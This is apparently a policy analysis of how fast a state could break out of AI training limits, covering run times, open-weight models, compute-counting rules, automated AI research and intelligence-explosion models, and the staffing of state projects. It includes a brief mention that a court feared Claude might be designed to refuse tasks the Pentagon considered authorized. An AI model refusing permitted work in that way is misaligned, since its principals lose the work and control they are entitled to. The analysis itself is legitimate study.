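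More chips may not shorten what remains, because each attempt takes time. An attempt in Composer 2.5's training could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 300,000 tokens takes 50 minutes. Khatri and colleagues' longest run had 7,400 steps, which would take 257 days if each step waited for a new attempt of that length. Developers avoid most of the waiting by training on attempts that a slightly older version of the model began. Letting training run up to eight steps ahead worked best in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, and would cut the 257 days to 32. These numbers come from different projects, so 32 days is only an illustration, but it suggests that the shortest run times for small breakouts are too optimistic if the tasks are long.

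The table's two starting points are also generous while frontier runs keep growing. At the fivefold annual growth described earlier, a frontier model from a year ago took only a fifth as much computing as one from today. A model that took half as much would be about five months old, and one that took three-quarters as much would be two months old. But if an agreement froze the size of training runs, companies could bring their models up to the limit, and the share already done would be the limit divided by the size of the run the state is aiming for. A state whose permitted models used 10²⁷ FLOP would have completed a fifth of a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

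### Where the uranium comparison fails

Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes 73% of the work needed to reach weapon grade, almost the same as the three-quarters in the table. A state that has done three-quarters of a planned training run knows how much computation is left but, unlike the owner of that uranium, doesn't know what the remaining work will produce.

That may be enough if the goal is a FLOP total. If the goal is a capability, such as automated research, nobody can say what fraction of the work is complete. The model might reach that capability sooner than planned or level off below it, whereas uranium enriched to 60% can always be enriched to 90%. If the model levelled off, the state would have to start again with a larger network, and much of its earlier computation would be wasted.

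More past computation doesn't always make a better starting point either. OpenAI already had GPT-4.5 when it built GPT-5 on a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did this because the experiments needed to post-train a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or computing. A state in a hurry would face the same choice, and might get a better model sooner by starting from one trained with less computation.

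Starting from an existing commercial model can therefore save anywhere from almost no time to nearly the whole training run. A rival would be wise to plan for the high end, because the state can try this shortcut while also starting a larger run in case it fails.

### Open weights as a starting stock

Governments without a frontier developer can start from open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The estimate is based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

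The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for a visual test based on assembling furniture. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, reports a gap of three to seven months on the same index since R1, but warns that standard tests don't use the software that developers train their models to work in. Open models have improved a great deal in practical use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that made closed models profitable.

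The same starting stock looks much smaller when measured in FLOP. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, pretraining took 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1% of the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that puts Kimi K2.5 almost three years behind. Grok 4 is an extreme comparison, since the models that use the most compute aren't always the best. Still, the contrast between three years and four months shows that a FLOP count is a poor measure of what a state gains by downloading a model. Better methods explain much of the difference, and distillation from closed models may explain some of it.

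The four-month lag is the time between the releases of comparable models, not the time a state would need to catch up. A newcomer might take longer to do the same work, or much less time if it could distill from the leader. Open weights would give a country with chips but no serious developer years of other people's work, but they help the United States less because it already has the best closed models. Every government knows which open models its rivals have because all of them can download the same files, whereas inspectors had to measure Iran's uranium. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. Even if every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, nobody could take back the files already released.

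### Cumulative or new computation

A rule that limits training has to specify whether computation done by someone else counts. If the rule counts only new computation, a state can start from the best available model and use its whole allowance to improve that model, or divide one large run into several smaller ones. If the rule counts the cumulative total, neither method works, but a company whose model has reached the limit can't legally train it further, even to fix a fault.

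Existing laws mostly set thresholds for cumulative training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that this covers the gains from newer reasoning systems unless regulators interpret "cumulative" quite broadly. He finds the same weakness in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and which President Trump revoked in 2025. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP but explicitly counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward the total.

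The EU has a different rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. If another company had turned V3 into R1, its 5% would have been well below that threshold, although the change in ability was large. Cursor's 85% share, if correct, would be more than five times Moonshot's original computation and far above the threshold. If nine companies in turn each added 30% to the computation used for the model they received, the total would grow more than tenfold without any of them exceeding a third.

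These rules decide who must file safety documents, so a few gaps may be tolerable. A limit meant to prevent breakout would have to be stricter, and cumulative counting would then require inspectors to know where every model came from, which can be hard to find out. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi, and that the company confirmed the connection only after users asked. Distillation is harder still to handle. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the computing used to train the larger model that generated its data. Including it could put a model trained on a few billion tokens of another model's answers over the limit at once, but leaving it out would let a state gain most of the larger model's ability with very little computing counted toward the limit.

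Cumulative counting is still the better basis for a limit, because it removes the advantage of splitting a run. The rule would need a small allowance for repairs, and the developer would have to declare any teacher model separately. But to work out the breakout time, a rival needs to estimate how much new computation the state would still have to do if it started from the best model the state could obtain, rather than rely on the cumulative total. That estimate falls whenever someone publishes a better model.

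## Could running existing models as AI researchers be a breakout without a new training run?

A state could also first use its existing models for AI research, without changing their weights. It would take the chips that serve customers and use them to run many copies of a permitted model, which would write training software, run small experiments and look for methods that need less computing. The state could begin almost at once because most of the chips would keep doing inference. The large training run would come later, once the state had better algorithms, and might be much shorter. Using models for research in this way is the start of what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion.

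### From chips to agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The number of agents a fleet can run at once is

$$n=\frac{N\times s\times u}{2\times P\times v}$$

where $N$, $s$ and $u$ have the same meaning as in the run-time formula, $P$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and $v$ is the number of tokens each agent generates per second. The 2 is the usual 2 FLOP per weight per token.

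Suppose the state assigns a million H100 equivalents, the model uses 100 billion weights per token, and each agent generates 100 tokens a second. Utilization is the hardest input to choose. The 5% used earlier for generating text may be too high here because agents keep long records of their work in memory. The middle case therefore uses 1%. At that rate, each chip generates 50 tokens a second and all the chips together generate 50 million, enough for 500,000 agents to work at once.

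| Case | Weights per token | Utilization | Tokens per second per chip | Agents on a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, short texts | 50 billion | 5% | 500 | 5 million |
| Middle case | 100 billion | 1% | 50 | 500,000 |
| Large model, long texts | 500 billion | 1% | 10 | 100,000 |

All of these inputs are assumptions, but we can compare them with one real fleet. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. In the middle case, those agents would need 60,000 H100 equivalents, about 5% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. That share seems plausible. On the same assumptions, the state could run about 17 times as many agents as that platform.

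Half a million agents working around the clock put in as many hours as 2.1 million people working 40-hour weeks. How much research they would do is much harder to estimate. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that standard growth models treat researchers as interchangeable. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

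Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. AI can do a share $\alpha$ of them and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited copies of the AI, total research output can't exceed

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the people would produce alone. Here $\sigma$ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. By this formula the ceiling is about 6 times human output if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. A state with a million chips and a model that can do half the work would run into that ceiling long before it ran out of agents.

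### The feedback condition

The best-known argument that such research could speed itself up is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Eth and Davidson assume an AI system that can do all AI research without people. Soon after building one, a developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. They would find better software, which would let the same chips run more or better researchers, and those would find further improvements. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware. Acceleration is hard to sustain because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

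Economists usually write this balance as

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the level of the software, $R$ is research effort and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the simplest case AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of them. Then $R$ is proportional to $A$, the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and progress keeps accelerating if

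$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}>1.$$

$r$ is roughly how many times the software doubles when total research effort doubles. If $r$ is above 1, each round of improvement adds more research effort than the next round needs.

Eth and Davidson estimate the returns by comparing how fast software has improved, in AI and other parts of computer science, with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They find that software has probably improved faster, which in their model implies acceleration. They think the first systems that can fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months.

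Whether $r$ is just above or just below 1 makes a fairly small difference to how long a breakout takes. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the agents double the software's efficiency in the first two months. With $r$ at 1.2, a 32-fold improvement takes 8.7 months. With $r$ at 0.8, progress slows over time, but the same improvement still takes only 11.5 months. It would take 38 months at a threefold gain per year, the past rate that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses in its calculations. Most of the time saved therefore comes from the initial jump in speed, and a rival would still have reason to worry even if it expected progress to slow. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden) treats the initial speed-up as a separate input to its model, along with $r$ and the distance to the limits of what software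 can achieve.

Eth and Davidson assume full automation, which no state has yet. Tadepalli's version allows for partial automation. In it, an explosion requires returns above 1 from both efficiency (the research output per chip on tasks AI can already do) and capability (the share of tasks AI can do). Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them, and its historical rate of improvement is the largest source of uncertainty. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations where that rate was in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

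A state that hopes to avoid training altogether would probably struggle to meet both conditions. With the old weights, its agents could make inference more efficient and improve the software around the model, but this would probably add only modestly to the share of tasks they can do. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency gains alone eventually stall because the tasks AI can't do slow down the rest. To raise the share of tasks AI can do much further, the state would have to post-train the model or train a new one. The feedback could therefore start without a training run but would probably need one to continue.

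### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition in a form that someone could measure:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. The authors set it to 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The last term is how much better models get when algorithms improve. It is about 6.5 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle term is how much each extra point increases research effort. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, each point has to increase research effort by at least 15%.

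To see how close developers are to this, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero, but Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold gain in a survey. That works out to 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and they think fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

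That conclusion depends heavily on the first term. The authors also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when gains from every stage of development are counted. If research effort only triples, the first term becomes 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither this calculation nor Tadepalli's simulations can settle the question until someone measures the rate of algorithmic progress better.

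### The computing that experiments need

Tadepalli's model covers only the computing that runs the agents. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas, usually by training models, and a state with a fixed number of chips can't run separate experiments for every agent.

The answer depends on how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose thinking and computing start out equally important, and a state increases only the thinking a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 2, effective research effort rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and at zero it doesn't rise at all.

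Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. When they measured computing in FLOP, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that thinking can replace computing well. When they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

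A software explosion is very unlikely under the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu show that it would then require each improvement to make the next so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff, and they consider this implausible.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. The data set has only 27 observations, one per company per year. The paper also assumes that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's later breakdown of OpenAI's spending suggests a very different ratio, though it may define the categories differently. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

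Eth and Davidson acknowledge this obstacle, and that each new generation of models can take months to train. They answer that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs, so both could keep getting faster. This answer holds if useful experiments stay the same size. If they have to grow along with the best models, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment and for the full training run by the same factor, and the state can still run only as many experiments as before relative to its largest run.

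Large experiments would be scarce in the earlier example. Suppose the state uses half of its million chips for 250,000 agents and the other half for experiments, at 40% utilization. In a month it could run about 100 experiments at 1% of the size of Grok 4's training run, or one for every 2,400 agents. It could instead run about 10,000 experiments that are a hundred times smaller. The agents would have to learn most of what they need from the smaller experiments.

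Small experiments may also mislead AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm is useless below a certain amount of training compute. Researchers may have found methods that work this way because they expected their compute to keep growing. If so, a state with fixed compute could look for methods that help at its own scale, but nobody knows how many exist.

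An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides some direct evidence of what happens when a developer simply spends more on agents. METR had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. People needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1% gain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars. This was one run on one task, and a newer model might keep making progress for longer. Still, the result suggests that many of the 500,000 agents would find the same easy improvements.

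### How much AI research do AI systems already do?

The figure that attracted the most attention in 2026 came from Anthropic, which announced in September that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based the figure on about 15,000 tasks collected from July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated it was.

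The ratings use a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads," the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher. "Collaborates" is the level below "leads," where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous.

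The rise is striking, but Anthropic's own models did the rating, and a share of tasks doesn't measure a gain in speed. With 26% as the share of tasks AI can do, Tadepalli's formula implies that unlimited copies would raise research output to at most 2.2 times the human level. The comparison is loose, since AI also helps with most of the other tasks and people still supervise the 26%. That supervision takes time, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

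OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

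Estimates of how much faster people work with AI vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey and gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55-fold. By Cunningham and colleagues' method, that would be under 3% per index point. Anthropic also reports that its staff now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, METR researcher Kwa (2026) concludes from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. METR has also found that people who answer such surveys are poorly calibrated. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before full automation.

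If research were already going much faster, models should be improving faster too. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes mixed evidence. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests its Mythos models started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent results up to August 2026 show no recent acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

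*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is the best test of whether agents could do AI research without people. The researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The original authors graded the agents' papers and clearly rejected both. A second model with different surrounding software failed in the same ways.

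Other results look better for the agents. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97% in about a week, compared with 23% for two human researchers. In another Anthropic test, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time. The agents may have done better on the safety problem because it had a score to improve, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS test had to work out for themselves what would count as an answer. Two papers are a small sample, but they fit the companies' own accounts, in which people still choose what to work on.

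On this evidence, a state that tried this route in late 2026 would mostly be giving its human researchers the equivalent of a large engineering staff. That could speed up a project considerably, but the research would still need people. It is uncertain how long that will remain true. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested full automation by 2028, and a simple METR model forecasts that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

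### Results before and after the large run

The state would get some benefits within weeks and others only after training. The times in the table are assumptions for a state that already has a frontier model and experienced staff.

| Result | Training needed | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper inference, so more agents per chip | None | Days to weeks |
| Better tools and instructions for the agents | None | Weeks |
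| Better training methods | Many small experiments | 1–6 months |
| An existing model that does research better | Post-training | 1–4 months |
| A much stronger new model | A large run | Several months, including the research |

The quickest gains are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses a chip at 50% of its top speed and so can at most double in speed. Better training methods could bring much larger gains, but the state would have to train a model to benefit from them.

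Doing research before a large run doesn't necessarily shorten the whole breakout. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP takes 145 days on a million H100 equivalents. If agents first spend four months making training four times as efficient, the state can get the same result with a 36-day run of 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The total is then about 158 days, slightly longer than if the state had started training immediately. But the large run, which a limit on training would cover, is three-quarters shorter.

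A FLOP threshold on training would miss all four months of research. In the middle case, half a million agents use about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a week, all of it for inference. After a year the total would be about 3 × 10²⁶, still less than Grok 4's training run, because agents use the chips so inefficiently. The experiments would count as training, but one at 1% of Grok 4's size takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of a 10²⁶ threshold. With a 50-fold gain in efficiency, even the final run would fall below that threshold. A rival that watched only for large runs would get no warning during the research stage, and in this example it would have at most 36 days left once that stage ended.

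Adding inference to the total wouldn't solve this, since serving customers on the same chips can use just as many FLOP. A better trigger would be what the model can do or how the developer uses it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe two bills in the US Congress that take this approach. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown they can materially speed up AI research, and the FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use. These reports would help Washington more than a rival, which would not normally receive them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that outsiders currently depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. A state that was breaking out would presumably stop companies from publishing it.

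## How quickly could company researchers be moved into a state project?

The conversion and training times above assume that skilled engineers are ready to start. Most of those engineers work for companies. How long it would take to bring them into a state project depends mainly on whether the state has to move them or can leave them where they are. One common view is that bringing them in would be the slowest step.

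### Who is needed, and where they work

There seems to be no careful published estimate of the smallest team that could run a frontier project, but the credits in technical papers give a rough idea. DeepSeek listed about 200 people for V3, including data labelers and business staff. Meta listed more than 500 for Llama 3, and Google listed over 3,000 for Gemini 2.5. These lists include people who helped only briefly and leave out most of the technicians who keep data centers running. It is reasonable to assume that a state would need 100 to 300 people with recent experience of frontier training, plus a larger support staff that is easier to find.

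The researchers work for a small number of companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that governments could regulate frontier AI by focusing on 5 to 10 very large companies. Most of the American developers are around San Francisco, but Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where the US government has much less power over individual employees. The main Chinese developers are in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

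Many researchers at American companies are foreign. MacroPolo, a former think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of top researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. These figures show where people studied, and some have since become American citizens. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI based on more than 100 interviews, says that Chinese nationals make up "a large fraction" of frontier researchers at American labs, but gives no number. China depends much less on foreigners. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of about 200 DeepSeek authors found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS in 2022 were Chinese.

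### Leaving the team in place

The quickest method is for the government to hire the company to build a different model. The staff keep their offices, code and managers. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. They expected a public-private partnership, with officials overseeing the work and its security.

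The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, ended up with a similar arrangement. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, planned to put the Los Alamos physicists in uniform, but two he wanted, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, opposed this. Bacher agreed to come, but wrote that his acceptance letter would also be his resignation if the laboratory became military. Groves gave way, and the University of California ran Los Alamos under contract.

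US agencies can let a contractor start work before agreeing on a final price, so a willing company could probably begin within two to six weeks, though this range is an assumption. Belfield proposes a much slower partnership between the United States and its allies, which would begin with a pilot project and later absorb the companies' own efforts. He says building such institutions could take years or decades, but a state attempting breakout would have no reason to wait for allies to agree.

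### Building a new team

A state could instead recruit people one by one. Three earlier efforts show how long this takes.

| Project | Start | Team assembled | First major result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Groves takes command, September 1942 | Laboratory opens after 7 months | First nuclear test after 34 months |
| xAI | Incorporated March 2023 | 12 founders announced after 4 months | Grok 3, a frontier model, after 23 months |
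| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Announced to staff June 2025 | More than 50 recruits after about 2 months | Muse Spark after 9 months |

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, first thought that 50 scientists and 50 technicians would be enough. Groves tripled the total. By the end of 1944 about 5,700 people lived there, including families. The bomb took 34 months partly because other sites had to make the uranium and plutonium, so that figure is a poor measure of how fast the project could hire.

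Hardware also slowed xAI. The company released its first model within eight months of incorporation, but that model was well behind the best. xAI had to build Colossus before it could train Grok 3. Meta already had chips, data and thousands of engineers, so its nine months are closer to what a state with a large fleet of chips might manage.

Meta offered some researchers more than $100 million, and several recruits still left Meta within weeks. A government would struggle to match that pay unless it hired through a contractor. The law would be less of an obstacle in California, which doesn't enforce agreements that keep employees from joining a competitor. DeepMind has held some British staff to such agreements for up to a year, according to press reports.

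Based on this record, a state might need 2 to 6 months to assemble a core team and 9 to 24 months to produce a competitive model. The longer time includes building a data center.

### Security clearances

A secret project would normally require clearances. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of first Top Secret clearances took about eight months. Harris and Harris's sources say the process is too slow and doesn't use much of the available information, including some public records. They suggest government-certified private vetting and wider use of Limited Access Authorizations, which let some noncitizens work with classified information below Top Secret.

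Harris and Harris also want investigators to ask about relatives and past travel, monitor communications, and inspect phones and laptops. Ideally, researchers would move to new buildings far from cities, where foreign agents would find it harder to eavesdrop. They concede that such measures slow research and that some people would refuse to move, but suspect that many of the best researchers would accept the conditions rather than be left behind.

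A state in a hurry could skip most of this vetting at first. Oppenheimer had been running the Los Alamos laboratory for months when Groves ordered his clearance in July 1943, over the objections of Army security officers. Company researchers also know their employer's methods already, so letting them continue gives them little new to leak. Leaks are still a real risk, even with vetting. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had passed his and gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

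If the state insisted on full clearances, granting them would take longer than a 145-day training run, and the project would lose anyone the state couldn't clear. If 40% of a 300-person team were foreign nationals and the state excluded them all, 180 people would remain. That would still be within the assumed range, but it would leave much less room for resignations.

### Powers to compel

The US government's main power over companies comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require a company to accept a contract needed for national defense and to put that work ahead of other customers' orders. Under the usual regulations, a company must answer such an order within 10 to 15 working days. But it may refuse an order for a service it doesn't normally provide, so a developer could argue in court that it doesn't sell the model the government wants.

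The act also excludes contracts of employment. The government might be able to order a company to do the work, but it couldn't use the act to stop an engineer from resigning. The Constitution bans forced labor. Courts allow military conscription, but Congress would have to authorize a draft. The Selective Service System plans to deliver the first draftees 193 days after authorization, starting with 20-year-olds, and few people that age have experience running large training jobs. Foreign staff are easier to pressure because someone on an H-1B work visa generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor after leaving a job, but those who feel threatened may go home.

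China's government has broader powers. Its 2017 intelligence law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and its 2010 mobilization law lets the state requisition civilian property and call up adults for defense service. Under its military-civil fusion policy, officials have spent more than a decade setting up ways to move commercial technology into the armed forces.

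Beijing also appears to be making it harder for AI staff to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, and that local officials called headhunters and told them to stop recruiting its staff. These reports cover only some companies and people, but they suggest that China could keep a team together more easily than the United States could.

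China doesn't seem to be using these powers to assemble a single AI project. Chan testified in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal is to spread AI through the economy, not to reach AGI. A breakout would require them to change that policy, after which they could probably direct a domestic company within days or weeks.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best recent evidence of how far Washington can push an unwilling AI company is its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses," according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination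 on 3 March. The Pentagon had also reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but it didn't do so. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of the talks breaking down.

Courts have since disagreed about the punishment. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defense work, but the ruling does not shut Anthropic out of the rest of the government. The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon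 considered authorized.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

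The government could exclude Anthropic quickly, but a breakout would require getting the company's staff to work on the state's project. Seventeen former national security officials who supported a rehearing pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cyber capabilities. The appeals ruling came 210 days after Hegseth's announcement, which is longer than a 145-day training run. There is no sign that Anthropic has accepted the Pentagon's terms.

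This is only moderate evidence that a company could keep refusing to cooperate during a breakout. The dispute concerned the use of finished models, the Pentagon had other suppliers, and nobody tested the Defense Production Act in court. In an emergency, judges might defer to the president and executives might feel obliged to help. The designation could also make other companies more willing to cooperate. The former officials similarly worry that developers will stop adopting safeguards if the Pentagon can punish companies for adopting them.

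### The Super Intelligence Force

The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026 is so far a task force that coordinates policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, rather than a state AI project. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not operate as a research laboratory.

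The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The charter reportedly also raises the question of whether the law should require such warnings (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The White House said the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*).

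The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as protecting American AI from foreign states, criminal groups and fraud. Neither group is known to have the power to reassign researchers or take over a company, but regular contact between security officials and the labs could make a later contract quicker to arrange.

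### Is talent the slowest step?

| Method | Time until the team is at work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a willing company | 2–6 weeks | Assumption |
| Recruiting individuals | 2–6 months, then 9–24 months in total to a competitive model | Meta and xAI |
| US order to an unwilling company | 2–4 weeks if it complies, 6 months or more if it fights in court | Assumption, compared with the Anthropic case |
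| Chinese order to a company | Days to weeks | Assumption |

Staffing is the slowest step if the state builds a new organization, but usually not if it leaves a willing team in place. In that case, the two to six weeks of contract talks can overlap with converting the chips, and a large training run takes months. The talks could still take longer than a 14.5-day run on a million chips. In China, computing power is probably a tighter limit than staffing. Chan says that shortages of chips and capital hold back Chinese AI companies, and he credits their researchers with real innovations.

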